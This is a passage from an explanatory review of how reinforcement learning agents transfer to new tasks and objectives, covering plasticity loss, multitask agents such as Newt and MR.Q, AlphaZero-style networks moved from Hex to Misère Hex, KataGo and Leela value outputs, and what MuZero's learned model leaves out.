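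The usual comparison with a fresh network does not separate these. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if training cannot improve it as effectively as a freshly initialised one, and a network misled by its old knowledge would meet that definition too. Other experiments can pull the explanations apart:

| Experiment | If old knowledge is to blame | If the network has lost plasticity |
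|---|---|---|
| Vary the task that came first | Slow learning after some tasks, normal after others | Slow learning after any long training |
| Put trained layers back into their own game | Fast learning | Slow learning |
| Feed the old features to a fresh network | Slow learning | Normal learning |

The robot results suggest that old knowledge, rather than plasticity loss, was mainly what made new tasks harder to learn. The harm depended on which task came first, and a network that could not learn to push could still learn to close a window. Ahn and colleagues also measured four supposed signs of plasticity loss during the pushing task. Two, many inactive units and a narrow range of features, suggested a loss, while the other two suggested the opposite. Four published remedies for plasticity loss left the success rate far below that of a fresh network.

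Their best evidence comes from a variant in which they completely reset the learning network but gave it features from a second network that stored the earlier skill. The reset network still struggled to learn to push, but it learned when they removed those features. A reset network has its full capacity to learn, so in this case the old features themselves must have interfered.

One Atari study suggests the opposite. In *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, Tyo and Lipton trained Rainbow agents (another descendant of DQN) on Berzerk, Krull and River Raid. They copied the first two or four of a network's five layers into a new network and gave the remaining layers random weights. They trained some of these new networks on the same game the copied layers came from. In Krull, the copied layers made learning faster and the final score higher, but in Berzerk they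 made no real difference.

In River Raid, however, networks with four transplanted and frozen layers never learned to play usefully, even when the layers came from a good River Raid player. The features in those layers must have been useful for River Raid, because the original network needed only one more layer to play well with them. Results improved when Tyo and Lipton let the transplanted layers change, but a network trained from scratch still learned faster and reached a higher final score than any network with transplanted layers. With three runs per condition, this is suggestive at most, but it does show that a network can contain good features for a task and still be a poor starting point for learning it, as in the altered Breakout.

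### What a reset recovers

Plasticity loss can occur without any change of task. Nikishin and colleagues identified one cause in 2022 and named it primacy bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that an agent like DQN fills its memory of past play gradually, so training draws on the earliest moments far more often than on later ones. The network fits those early moments too closely, distorting its features for the rest of training. The remedy is to periodically reset the last layers to new random weights while keeping the memory. This removes the distorted features, and the agent can relearn quickly from that memory.

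*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that plasticity loss is greatest very early in training and that the drop after each further reset gets smaller. In a small experiment, *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) found that resets did not cure the bias unless the agent also relied less on old memories, and that adding layers to the network during training helped further.

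These resets work because the stored experience still matches the task. After the objective changes, the stored rewards are wrong, even if the record of where each action led is still correct. Resetting only the last layer, as Sabatelli and Geurts did between games, keeps the features learned earlier, which can help or hinder learning the new task.

Ahn and colleagues train a fresh network on each new task and then copy its behaviour into a second network, which also rehearses a small sample of behaviour from the earlier tasks. The second network hardly forgets, with an average loss of success on old tasks of at most 0.05, against 0.50 to 0.90 for ordinary fine-tuning with SAC. But the scores in the two right-hand columns of their results are all close to zero, which is by definition the level of a fresh network. A full reset removes any head start from earlier tasks along with the handicap,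 so the combined agent ends up with both skills but needs as much training to learn the second as it would from scratch.

### Pretraining on several tasks

Training on one task does not push an agent to learn features that suit another. Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues made this point about humans and Atari networks. If they are right, varied training should make retraining easier. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) tested agents pretrained in three settings that differ in how much the tasks have in common.

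The first was Coinrun, a platform game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. Agents trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and then had 2 million steps of fine-tuning on each of 20 new levels. They did better than agents with no earlier training, and the advantage was clear when they had trained on many levels. The objective was the same in every level, and only the layout and colours changed.

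In RLBench, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, both the objects and the objectives changed. Agents trained on ten tasks, such as picking up a cup, and then learned an eleventh. RLBench gives a reward only for success, so a fresh agent can try for a long time without receiving one. The same problem kept fresh Kangaroo agents from ever reaching the joey. Without any demonstrations of the new task, the fine-tuned agents did far better than fresh ones. One or two demonstrations helped the fresh agents a good deal and the fine-tuned agents less, which suggests that pretraining had already made the first reward much easier to find.

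Atari was the exception. Agents pretrained on up to ten games were then trained for 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, on each of Pong, Assault, Battle Zone, Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider. The results varied widely from game to game, and overall a network trained from scratch was competitive. One agent pretrained on ten games did clearly better than the network trained from scratch in Assault, but worse in Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider. Mandi and colleagues note that ten games may be too few to learn generally useful features. The other common explanation is that Atari games have too little in common for any features to carry over. The robot arm results support this second explanation, because ten tasks were enough there.

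Mandi and colleagues also assumed that an agent can always tell from a single image which task it is in, so their pretrained agents received no description of the task. This assumption is reasonable for Pong and Breakout, but it means the experiments never required an agent to pursue two different objectives in the same scene.

### Agents trained on dozens or hundreds of tasks

Early general agents learned many tasks from recorded data rather than by trial and error. Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, learned by imitating more than 63 million recorded demonstrations. TD-MPC2, from 2023, used reinforcement learning, but on a fixed dataset of 545 million steps recorded from specialist agents across 80 robot-control tasks. Since 2025, several teams have trained a single network on many tasks while it acts in all of them.

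Some of this work is about learning the training tasks themselves. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) presents ScaleZero, a single agent that learns 26 Atari games from its own play. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) covers the same number of games with 12 specialised modules inside one network, and its agent also succeeds in 74.5% of attempts across Meta-World's 50 tasks. These results show that one network can hold many skills, but not that it can learn a new one quickly.

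Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) also tested agents on new tasks in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*. Their method, BRC, uses value networks of up to a billion parameters and gives each task an embedding, a short list of numbers that the network receives as input and that training adjusts. They report 283 training tasks, but these were divided among several separately trained agents, none of which learned more than 85. They used another 64 tasks to test transfer.

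In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) went further with Newt, a successor of TD-MPC2 that trains on 200 tasks at once, including walking, handling objects, navigating mazes and playing 27 Atari games. Newt receives a written instruction for each task and starts from 10 to 40 demonstrations of it. It learns a world model and uses it to plan. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a competing agent called MR.Q on tasks from the same collection. Like Newt, MR.Q learns to predict what will happen next, but it uses the predictions only to improve its features, not to plan.

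| Agent | Training | New tasks | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newt | 200 tasks, 100 million steps | 20 | 0.192 | 0.868 after 100,000 steps |
| Fresh network | none | the same 20 | 0.013 | 0.480 after 100,000 steps |
| Newt, shorter training | 200 tasks, 10 million steps | 28 | 0.09 | 0.55 after 200,000 steps |
| MR.Q | 200 tasks, 10 million steps | the same 28 | 0.13 | 0.62 after 200,000 steps |

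(The scores are averages on a common scale. The two sets of new tasks differ, so the upper and lower halves of the table are not comparable.)

Newt's lead over the fresh network is large, the opposite of what most single-game networks showed. But Newt also needed 100 million steps of earlier training, which is worthwhile only if the same weights serve for many new tasks. The comparison between MR.Q and Newt shows which kind of pretraining works better, not how much either one gains over starting afresh. MR.Q did better on 17 of the 28 tasks. This suggests that a network can benefit from having learned to predict its surroundings even if it does no planning, at least after some retraining.

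The newer agents may retrain well partly because their networks stay easier to train, and not only because of the variety of tasks. BRC's largest gains came from its bigger, normalised value network, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) lists normalisation layers among the remedies for plasticity loss. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also found that MR.Q had far fewer inactive units than a version without the predictive training.

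Nauman and colleagues trained the same agent design on three, six or nine tasks for a humanoid robot, then moved it to three new tasks. Training on more tasks gave better results on the new ones, as did using bigger networks, so variety helped in its own right. After this varied training, keeping the old weights worked better than loading only the old data into the memory of a fresh network. For an agent with primacy bias, by contrast, it can be best to discard the weights and keep the data.

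### New objectives or new surroundings

BRC's most striking result required no retraining of the network. After learning to manipulate objects of 85 shapes with a simulated hand, the agent was given 29 new objects. Nauman and colleagues froze the network and tried out embeddings from the old objects, using about 300 steps of experience to choose the best one for each new object. The success rate was over 90%. However, even a randomly chosen embedding gave satisfactory results, so the new objects apparently required much the same behaviour as the old ones. The agent generalised very well to new shapes, but its objective hardly changed.

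Newt's 20 new tasks include new robot bodies as well as new things to do, and the average score combines them. Written instructions can give Newt a new objective, but an accurate instruction sometimes worked worse than an inaccurate one. Hansen, Su and Wang tried ten new object-handling tasks. When the instruction named the unfamiliar object to push, Newt succeeded in 0.3% of attempts. When they replaced the name with "cube", which was false but familiar from training, it succeeded in 21%. For picking objects up, it succeeded in 10.5% of attempts with the correct name and 0% with "cube".

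So in the pushing tasks, the network already had some of the skill, but the unfamiliar word kept it from using that skill. Newt had little chance to learn what individual words contribute because each training task had only one fixed instruction. Lampinen and McClelland's agent failed in a similar way when it kept collecting red objects after receiving a description in which blue was now good.

Newt can pursue different objectives in the same surroundings if it has trained on them. In RoboDesk, one of its ten groups of tasks, the robot faces the same desk in six tasks, and nothing in its observations shows which object it should move. Instructions improved Newt's training scores most in groups like this one. Training on five of the six tasks and testing on the last would be a much cleaner test than a new game or a new robot, because almost nothing but the objective would change. Comparing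 the result with a fresh network trained on the sixth task would show how much the other five had helped.

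## AlphaZero-style players when the winning condition is reversed

Board games allow nearly as clean a test as RoboDesk would. The board, pieces and legal moves can stay the same while one rule change turns every win into a loss. Hex has a well-known variant of this kind, and researchers have trained networks on each version and had them play the other version.

Those networks follow the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program was trained to superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Unlike a DQN, AlphaZero has a built-in planner that works with the exact rules of the game. It resembles the map-holder in the corridor, which could walk to a new goal without any new trials, so one might expect AlphaZero to cope with a new winning condition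 just as easily.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces two outputs from shared layers. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess at how good the move is. The value head estimates the expected result for the player to move, on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win).

The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations:

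1. Starting from the current position, the search follows moves that are already in the tree, choosing at each step the move with the highest selection score (given below).
2. When it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and asks the network for its two outputs. If the game is over in that position, the search uses the true result under the rules instead of the network's estimate.
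3. It passes the value back up the tree and updates the average for every move on the way.
4. After several hundred rounds, the program plays the move that the search tried most often.

For the selection score, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the version in KataGo, a strong Go program built on AlphaZero's method:

score of a move = V + 1.1 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

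V is the average value, for the player making the move, of the positions the search has examined beyond it. P is the policy head's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and the total covers all moves available in that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves to which the policy head gives a high probability and which the search has not yet tried much.

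AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, starting from random weights. Each finished game supplies a result z, and each search supplies a list π of how often it tried each move. Training then reduces the error

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty for large weights, where v is the value head's estimate and p the policy head's probabilities. The value head thus learns to predict who will win, and the policy head learns to imitate the search. Better outputs make the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network better examples to learn from.

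AlphaZero's objective is therefore in three places, and a programmer can edit only one of them directly:

| Part | Origin | After wins and losses swap |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | programmed | still correct |
| Scoring of finished games | programmed | correct once someone edits the rule |
| Search procedure | programmed | works as before |
| Value head | learned | still estimates success at the old game |
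| Policy head | learned | still suggests good moves for the old game |

(MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns its own model of the game instead of searching with the programmed rules.)

### A new network for each set of rules

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, and nearly the same settings, for chess, shogi and Go. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both "general *and* strong". The learning method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and no network had to play a game other than its own. DeepMind (2018) put the training time at about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, on thousands of specialised chips.

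In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues at DeepMind worked with former world champion Vladimir Kramnik to study how nine small changes to the rules of chess, such as removing castling, would affect the game. They too trained a new AlphaZero network from scratch for each variant, for a million steps.

Eight of the nine changes affect how the pieces can move. In the ninth, a player who stalemates the opponent wins instead of drawing, so only the objective changes. This had a small effect on the balance of the game. When AlphaZero played itself at one second per move, White's average score was 53.0% under the new stalemate rule and 51.8% in ordinary chess.

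Tomašev and colleagues didn't need to reuse the ordinary chess network, because AlphaZero could play the equivalent of decades of human games in a day. Their study therefore doesn't show how well the old network would have played under the changed rules. Most of what it had learned would probably still apply, because most chess games never come near a stalemate.

### Hex and Misère Hex

Reversing the winning condition of Hex is a far more drastic change. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. One tries to connect the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and the other the left and right edges. A draw is impossible because on a full board exactly one player has connected their edges. In Misère Hex the moves are the same, but the player who connects their two edges loses.

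Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero-style networks on variants of nine board games in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They used Ludii, a system that describes hundreds of games in a common language. Piette, Stephenson and colleagues (2021) explain in *General Board Game Concepts* that a Ludii description lists the rules for ending a game separately from the rules for moving. Changing a single option therefore switches Hex to Misère Hex, and the search then scores finished games correctly.

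The team trained one network on Misère Hex with an 11×11 board and five on ordinary Hex with boards from 7×7 to 19×19. Each trained for 20 hours on eight graphics processors. The networks contain only layers that apply the same small pattern detectors all over the board, so they can play on boards of other sizes without any change to their weights.

Each network then played 300 games of every other variant against the specialist, the network trained on that variant. Both sides ran 800 rounds of search per move. Afterwards the team trained each transferred network for 20 more hours on the new variant and repeated the match. In a third version, they reset the final layers before the two heads to random weights, then did the same extra training. The table gives the transferred network's share of wins.

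| Trained on | Tested on | No retraining | 20 more hours | 20 more hours, final layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex 7×7 | Misère 11×11 | 0.00% | 56.67% | 87.33% |
| Hex 9×9 | Misère 11×11 | 0.00% | 93.67% | 96.33% |
| Hex 11×11 | Misère 11×11 | 0.00% | 98.33% | 93.00% |
| Hex 13×13 | Misère 11×11 | 0.00% | 57.33% | 73.33% |
| Hex 19×19 | Misère 11×11 | 0.00% | 3.33% | 0.67% |
| Misère 11×11 | Hex 11×11 | 0.00% | 45.33% | 41.00% |
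| Misère 11×11 | Hex 13×13 | 0.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Hex 11×11 | Hex 13×13 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

The 11×11 Hex network won every game on a 13×13 board, a size it had not trained on, but lost every game on the 11×11 board when the winning condition was reversed (Misère Hex). After 20 hours of retraining, it beat the Misère specialist in 295 of 300 games, so its original weights were a good starting point for learning the new objective.

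### What the win rates can and cannot establish

The Hex network's score of 0 out of 300 means that it always lost to an opponent trained for Misère, not that it played at random. Soemers and colleagues did not include a random player, but the Hex network might well have done worse than one, since it had learned to build the chain that loses in Misère. Lampinen and McClelland's agent scored far below zero for a similar reason, as it kept collecting red objects.

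A network can score zero even when the objective has not changed. The 13×13 Hex network also lost every game of ordinary Hex on the 11×11 board, and the 19×19 network lost every game on every smaller board. These two had probably learned less, because games take longer on large boards and a network therefore gets less training in 20 hours. The 11×11 network is more informative, because it was clearly competent and its board did not change.

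The slow training on large boards also makes the 11×11 network's 100% score on the 13×13 board less impressive. The 13×13 specialist was weak enough to lose 77% of its games to a network trained on a 7×7 board. The result still shows that skill at Hex carries over to a larger board, but it doesn't show that the 11×11 network played well there in absolute terms.

In the 98.33% result, the retrained network had 40 hours of training in total and its opponent had 20. The result therefore shows that the Hex weights helped the network learn Misère, but not that learning Hex first is better than spending all 40 hours on Misère.

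Another of the team's experiments suggests that the extra training time alone did not produce the advantage. In Diagonal Hex, a chain runs through nearby cells that do not share a side. A network that trained on 11×11 Diagonal Hex for 20 hours and then on Misère Hex for 20 hours won only 23% of its games against the Misère specialist. The network that won 98.33% had trained for just as long, so its advantage probably came from what it had learned about ordinary Hex chains. It still won 93% when its final layers were reset, so most of the benefit must have come from the earlier ones.

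These figures come from single training runs, however, and the runs vary a lot. The team repeated the Diagonal Hex experiments after adjusting the transferred networks to the size of the specialists. Networks for the two games are already the same size, so the second set of results should simply repeat the first. The network from 11×11 Diagonal Hex again did badly at Misère (21%), but the score of the one from the 7×7 board fell from 49% to 9%. Playing 300 games accurately compares two particular networks, but it does not show how another training run would have turned out.

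The networks were also small, with 222,464 weights. Each layer had about 20 pattern detectors, compared with 256 in AlphaZero's. The experiment does not show whether a larger network would keep more general knowledge of the game or be more specialised in its original objective.

### Why some networks retrained badly

After retraining, the 19×19 Hex network won only 3.33% of its Misère games. This is severe negative transfer, since it would be expected to win half if its old weights had made no difference. General plasticity loss seems an unlikely cause, because the same network won 44.67% of its games against the 11×11 Hex specialist after retraining on ordinary 11×11 Hex. What the final layers had learned was not the main problem either, since the network won only 0.67% of its Misère games when those layers were reset. Something in the earlier layers apparently made Misère in particular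 hard to learn, but nobody has identified what.

In the other direction, the Misère network won 45.33% of 300 games at 11×11 Hex after retraining. That is hardly distinguishable from an even match, so its earlier training neither helped nor hurt much. Oddly, training on Hex first was much more useful for Misère than the reverse. Perhaps Misère is harder to learn from scratch, so the network trained only on Misère was still weak after 20 hours and earlier training on Hex gave a larger advantage.

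A theorem about Misère Hex gives some support to this guess. Lagarias and Sleator, in *Who Wins Misère Hex?*, proved that the second player can always win on a board with an odd number of rows, such as 11×11. If the two networks took turns to start, as is usual in such matches, the specialist could have won at least half of the games with perfect play. It won five out of 300, so it must have lost nearly all of the games in which it had a winning position from the start.

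The later journal version of the study is broader but reaches a similar conclusion. *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2024), a summary of that version, reports on 150 pairs of variants, with transfer in both directions. Transfer worked in many cases, with or without retraining, but there were also some cases of negative transfer.

Results for milder changes to the winning condition are harder to interpret. In Broken Line, players try to complete a diagonal line of stones. A network trained to make lines of five scored 49.67% against a specialist in lines of six, with no retraining, and the reverse match gave 47.17%. These scores could mean that transfer was nearly perfect or that almost every game was drawn, because some of the scores in this game only make sense if a draw counts as half a win.

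### Why the search did not rescue the old network

The planner in the corridor could follow its map all the way to the goal, but for most of a Hex game, nearly every line the search examines stops long before either player has connected two edges. On an 11×11 board, the first two moves alone can be played in 14,520 ways (121 first moves, each with 120 replies), while a search of 800 rounds adds at most 800 positions to its tree. The corrected scoring rule applies only to finished games, so on unfinished lines the search relies on the value head, which still gives high values to positions that are good for connecting.

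Suppose that the search has made 100 visits to the moves in some position. Move A strengthens the player's chain and move B avoids doing so. The old network likes A, with V = 0.8, P = 0.6 and 60 visits, and dislikes B, with V = −0.5, P = 0.01 and one visit. The selection scores are

A: 0.8 + 1.1 × 0.6 × 10/61 ≈ 0.91

B: −0.5 + 1.1 × 0.01 × 10/2 ≈ −0.45

The search keeps exploring A, although B may be the better move in Misère Hex. More rounds would help little unless they reached the end of the game, because they would mostly collect more of the same mistaken values. The policy head adds to the problem by steering the search towards the moves it rates highly, and Wu notes that a search with few rounds seldom departs far from them.

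Near the end of the game, the search begins to find true results. With five empty cells left, there are at most 325 continuations, counting every partial sequence of moves, and 800 rounds could cover them all. With six empty cells, there are up to 1,956. A selective search can look further ahead along a few lines, but by then a specialist has presumably had plenty of time to reach a position where every move loses.

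The same mechanism explains how retraining can work so well. Once the network plays Misère against itself, every finished game provides a correct result. The value head first learns to evaluate positions near the end, where results are easy to predict. The search can then use those evaluations a few moves earlier, and correct values spread back towards the opening, much as they did from the goal in the corridor. The network can also keep the features that detect chains and gaps, which matter whether a chain wins or loses.

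### Why reversing the sign of the value is not enough

Switching from Hex to Misère reverses the opponent's aim as well as the player's, which makes multiplying the value head's output by −1 an unreliable shortcut. The sign change does match the scoring of finished games, since every game that counts as 1 for a player in Hex counts as −1 for the same player in Misère. This kind of reversal was the easy case in the corridor, which had no opponent.

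The difficulty is that a value depends on how both players will continue. Let z be the result of a game of Hex for the player to move, a that player's choices and b the opponent's. With good play on both sides, the three quantities are

value in Hex = max over a of min over b of z

the same value with its sign reversed = min over a of max over b of (−z)

value in Misère = max over a of min over b of (−z)

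The second line gives the result in Misère when both players try to lose, and the third gives the result when both try to win. A Hex network with its sign reversed would therefore judge each position as if both players were going to continue by playing Hex well, which is a terrible way to play Misère.

Lagarias and Sleator's theorem shows that reversing the sign of a position's value in ordinary Hex does not always give its value in Misère Hex, where the winning condition is reversed. In ordinary Hex, the first player can force a win on a board of any size. John Nash argued that if the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then adopt that strategy, since an extra stone never does any harm. Reversing the sign would therefore make Misère Hex a win for the second player on every board, but the first player wins on boards with an even number of rows and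 the second player on boards with an odd number.

This is because the losing player can at least delay defeat until the board is full. A player loses by completing a chain, so whoever has to place the last stone loses. An even board has an even number of cells, so the second player places the last stone, while on an odd board the first player does. Whether the number of cells is odd or even doesn't affect who can win ordinary Hex, so training on that game would have done little to make a network keep track of it.

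On odd boards, the reversed value is correct for the empty board but can be wrong after one move. For example, if the first player opens in one of the two sharp corners of a 3×3 board in ordinary Hex, the second player wins by replying in the centre. The centre touches two empty cells on each of the second player's edges, and the first player can block only one of each pair. Under the reversed value, the corner would therefore be a winning opening in Misère, but according to the theorem, no opening wins on a 3×3 board.

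Reversed values are sometimes correct. On a 2×2 board, the openings that lose at Hex are exactly the ones that win at Misère. A search with reversed values might also avoid some blunders that the unaltered network makes. Soemers and colleagues did not test such a player, so its strength is unknown. It would still use the old policy head, which favours moves that are good for connecting. Inverting the policy's probabilities would not fix this, since a move can be bad in both games.

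### KataGo's score and komi

Some later programs predict more than a single expected result, which gives their users more information. In Go, each player gets a point for every place on the board that they occupy or surround, and the second player receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. The player with more points wins, whatever the margin. AlphaZero's value head learns only from the win or loss, so its training does not distinguish a large victory from a victory by half a point.

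To speed up learning, Wu gave KataGo extra outputs that predict the final difference in score and who will own each point on the board. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, comparing the predicted ownership with the final ownership reveals the error in that corner, which the loss alone would not. Together with other improvements, these outputs let KataGo overtake ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

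The score output is a whole probability distribution, so it can serve many objectives. For example, one move might leave the player 2 points ahead with probability 0.9 and 2 points behind with probability 0.1, while another might leave the player 20 points ahead with probability 0.6 and 10 points behind with probability 0.4.

| Objective | First move | Second move | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
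| Win | 0.9 | 0.6 | first |
| Win by more than 10 points | 0 | 0.6 | second |
| Highest average margin | 1.6 | 8 | second |
| Finish within 5 points of the opponent | 1 | 0 | first |

A programmer can switch between these objectives without retraining by changing how the search scores the predictions. KataGo already does this to a limited extent. Its search gives some weight to the expected score as well as to winning, and users can adjust that weight.

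KataGo's ownership predictions could in principle be used to pursue more unusual goals, such as holding as much of one corner as possible. A developer would first have to build them into the search, because KataGo uses them only in training, as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) points out.

These predictions have the same weakness as the reversed value, though usually in a milder form. They describe how the game will go if both sides keep playing as they did in training. Wu observes that strong players who are ahead prefer simple moves, and a player may give up a few points to keep a win safe. The predicted score would then be lower than the same player could get by playing for points. The search can correct for this within its tree, but beyond the tree it depends on predictions made for the old objective. The error should be small when the new objective calls for similar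 play, and large for an objective such as losing by as much as possible.

Raising the komi by 10 points, by contrast, changes the objective itself, because the first player must do 10 points better to win. Wu varied the komi at random during training, along with the board size and some other rules, and a single network learned to handle all of them. The network receives the komi as an input, so both of its heads can respond to it. With a high komi, the policy head can suggest riskier moves, and the value head can predict the result of a game in which both players know the komi. Changing how the search interprets an old prediction could not achieve this. However, the network had to train on many values of komi, and it has no such input for an objective that its training never varied.

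### Leela's wins, draws and losses

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program inspired by AlphaZero, offers a simpler adjustment. AlphaZero's single value cannot distinguish a certain draw from an even chance of winning or losing, because both average out at 0. Leela's newer networks give separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The search can then use

value = P(win) − P(loss) + d × P(draw)

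where d is how much a draw is worth. With d = 0 this is AlphaZero's value. A player who needs a win in the last round of a tournament could set d to −0.5, which makes the certain draw worth −0.5 and leaves the even gamble at 0. A player who needs only a draw could set d to 0.5 and would then prefer the draw.

The three probabilities still come from games in which a draw had its usual value, so they are most reliable when d is close to that value. They also don't help with a full reversal. Swapping the weights on winning and losing only flips the sign of the old estimate, which keeps the same mistaken assumption about how both players will continue.

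This adjustment also cannot reproduce the change that Tomašev and colleagues made to stalemate, although that change is much smaller. Leela's draw probability covers stalemates, repeated positions and every other kind of draw, so no choice of d can reward stalemate alone. If the new rule were programmed in, the search would correctly score any stalemate it reached. To account for stalemates further ahead, the network would need an extra output or some retraining.

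## MuZero and what its learned model leaves out

DeepMind's MuZero searches much as AlphaZero does, but uses a model of the game learned from experience. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, report that it matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set a record for the average score across 57 Atari games.

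The agent with a map of the corridor could plan for a new goal because its map covered everything the goal depended on, and because anyone could see which entry on the map was cell C. MuZero also plans with a model, but its training does not ensure that the learned model meets either condition, so MuZero may not be able to plan for every new objective.

### Three functions and a three-part loss

MuZero's network consists of three functions:

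s⁰ = h(recent observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h converts what the agent has just seen into a set of numbers called a hidden state, s⁰. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state. The prediction function f outputs a policy p and a value v, as AlphaZero's policy and value heads do. To examine a line of three moves, the search applies g three times, without producing a picture of the future screen or board at any step.

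For training, the algorithm picks a moment from recorded play, applies g to the next five actions that the agent really took, and compares the predictions with what happened. The loss, or training error, is

Σₖ [ error(uₖ, rᵏ) + error(zₖ, vᵏ) + error(πₖ, pᵏ) ]

plus a penalty for large weights. Here u is the reward that the agent received and π is how often the search tried each action. In board games z is the final result. In Atari it is the discounted reward over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the rest.

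All three targets depend on the training reward, because the search that produces π optimizes for that reward. The step from one hidden state to the next has no target of its own, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out. If the colour of the sky never affects the score, the loss is the same whether or not the hidden state records it. Schrittwieser and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the model has much less to predict when its hidden state doesn't have to match the real state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

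A programmer with a new objective would also find little in MuZero to edit. AlphaZero applies a scoring rule to the finished board, but MuZero's rewards come from g, which was trained to predict the old rewards. To reverse the objective, the programmer could change the sign of r, but the old values would still mislead the search, as they did in Misère Hex. To reward a Frostbite player for touching each ice floe once, the programmer would have to find the floes in the hidden state, whose numbers have no assigned meaning.

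### Value equivalence

The theory behind such models comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Planning by value repeatedly applies an update like the one that filled in the corridor table. For a policy π, a function v that gives each situation a value, and a situation s, the update is

T(s) = expected value of [r + γ v(s′)]

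where the model supplies the reward r and the next situation s′, and π chooses the action. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same T for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will get the same results from either model.

Adding a lamp and a switch to the corridor shows what this permits. The agent can now step left, step right or press the switch. Pressing it turns the lamp on in the real corridor but does nothing in a simplified model that has no lamp. The old reward is 1 for entering E, so a situation has the same value whether the lamp is on or off. The new reward is 1 for turning the lamp on, which ends the episode, and 0 for entering E.

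| | Pressing in C, old reward | Pressing in C, new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Real corridor | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 |
| Model without a lamp | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0 |

The two are value equivalent for every policy and every function that ignores the lamp, so an agent could plan perfectly for E with the simpler one. Given the new reward, the same agent would have no reason to press the switch. More search would not help, because no sequence of actions in the model lights the lamp.

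Grimm and colleagues also proved that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions. With S situations, A actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the dimension of the set of equivalent transition models (roughly, how many numbers in the model remain free) is at most

S × (S × A − m × k)

This reaches zero when m = A and k = S, and then only the true model is left. Training on more objectives should therefore leave a model less room to omit things, provided that the objectives depend on different things. (A later theorem about agents that can reach many goals makes a related point.)

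A single reward can also produce many value functions, since each policy has its own. Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero does well partly because its training involves many policies and many functions. But if neither the reward nor the policies ever depend on the lamp, none of the resulting value functions will either. The follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), again says that being able to ignore whatever is unrelated to the task is a benefit, which is true for a single task.

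### What the hidden states contain

In theory, MuZero's model may omit whatever it does not need, but a real network might keep much of it. One way to check is to train a decoder, a separate network that tries to redraw the screen from the hidden state. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, did this for two video games, without letting the decoder influence MuZero's training. In the maze game Chaser, the decoder could recover the character's precise position from the current hidden state, but not from the one predicted five steps ahead. The character's position affects the score, so the model had lost information that mattered even for the old objective.

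In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained the decoder together with the model, which should make the hidden states retain more of the image. In Go, the decoded stones stayed clear until many moves into the prediction. In the Atari games, small moving objects were reconstructed worst. The Breakout ball was missing even from the decoded image of the current screen, and the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man were blurred.

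The hidden state almost certainly holds some information about where the ball is, even though the ball is missing from the decoded picture. This Breakout agent scored 359, close to the 383 of an agent trained without a decoder, and it could hardly have done that without such information. The ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error. Decoding was also worse for situations from early in training, which the finished agent no longer met. This is more worrying for new objectives, because they could easily send the agent into similar situations.

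### Searching among unfamiliar actions

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how well MuZero's models predict the consequences of actions the agent would not normally take. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the sum of discounted rewards predicted by the model with the actual sum in the real environment.

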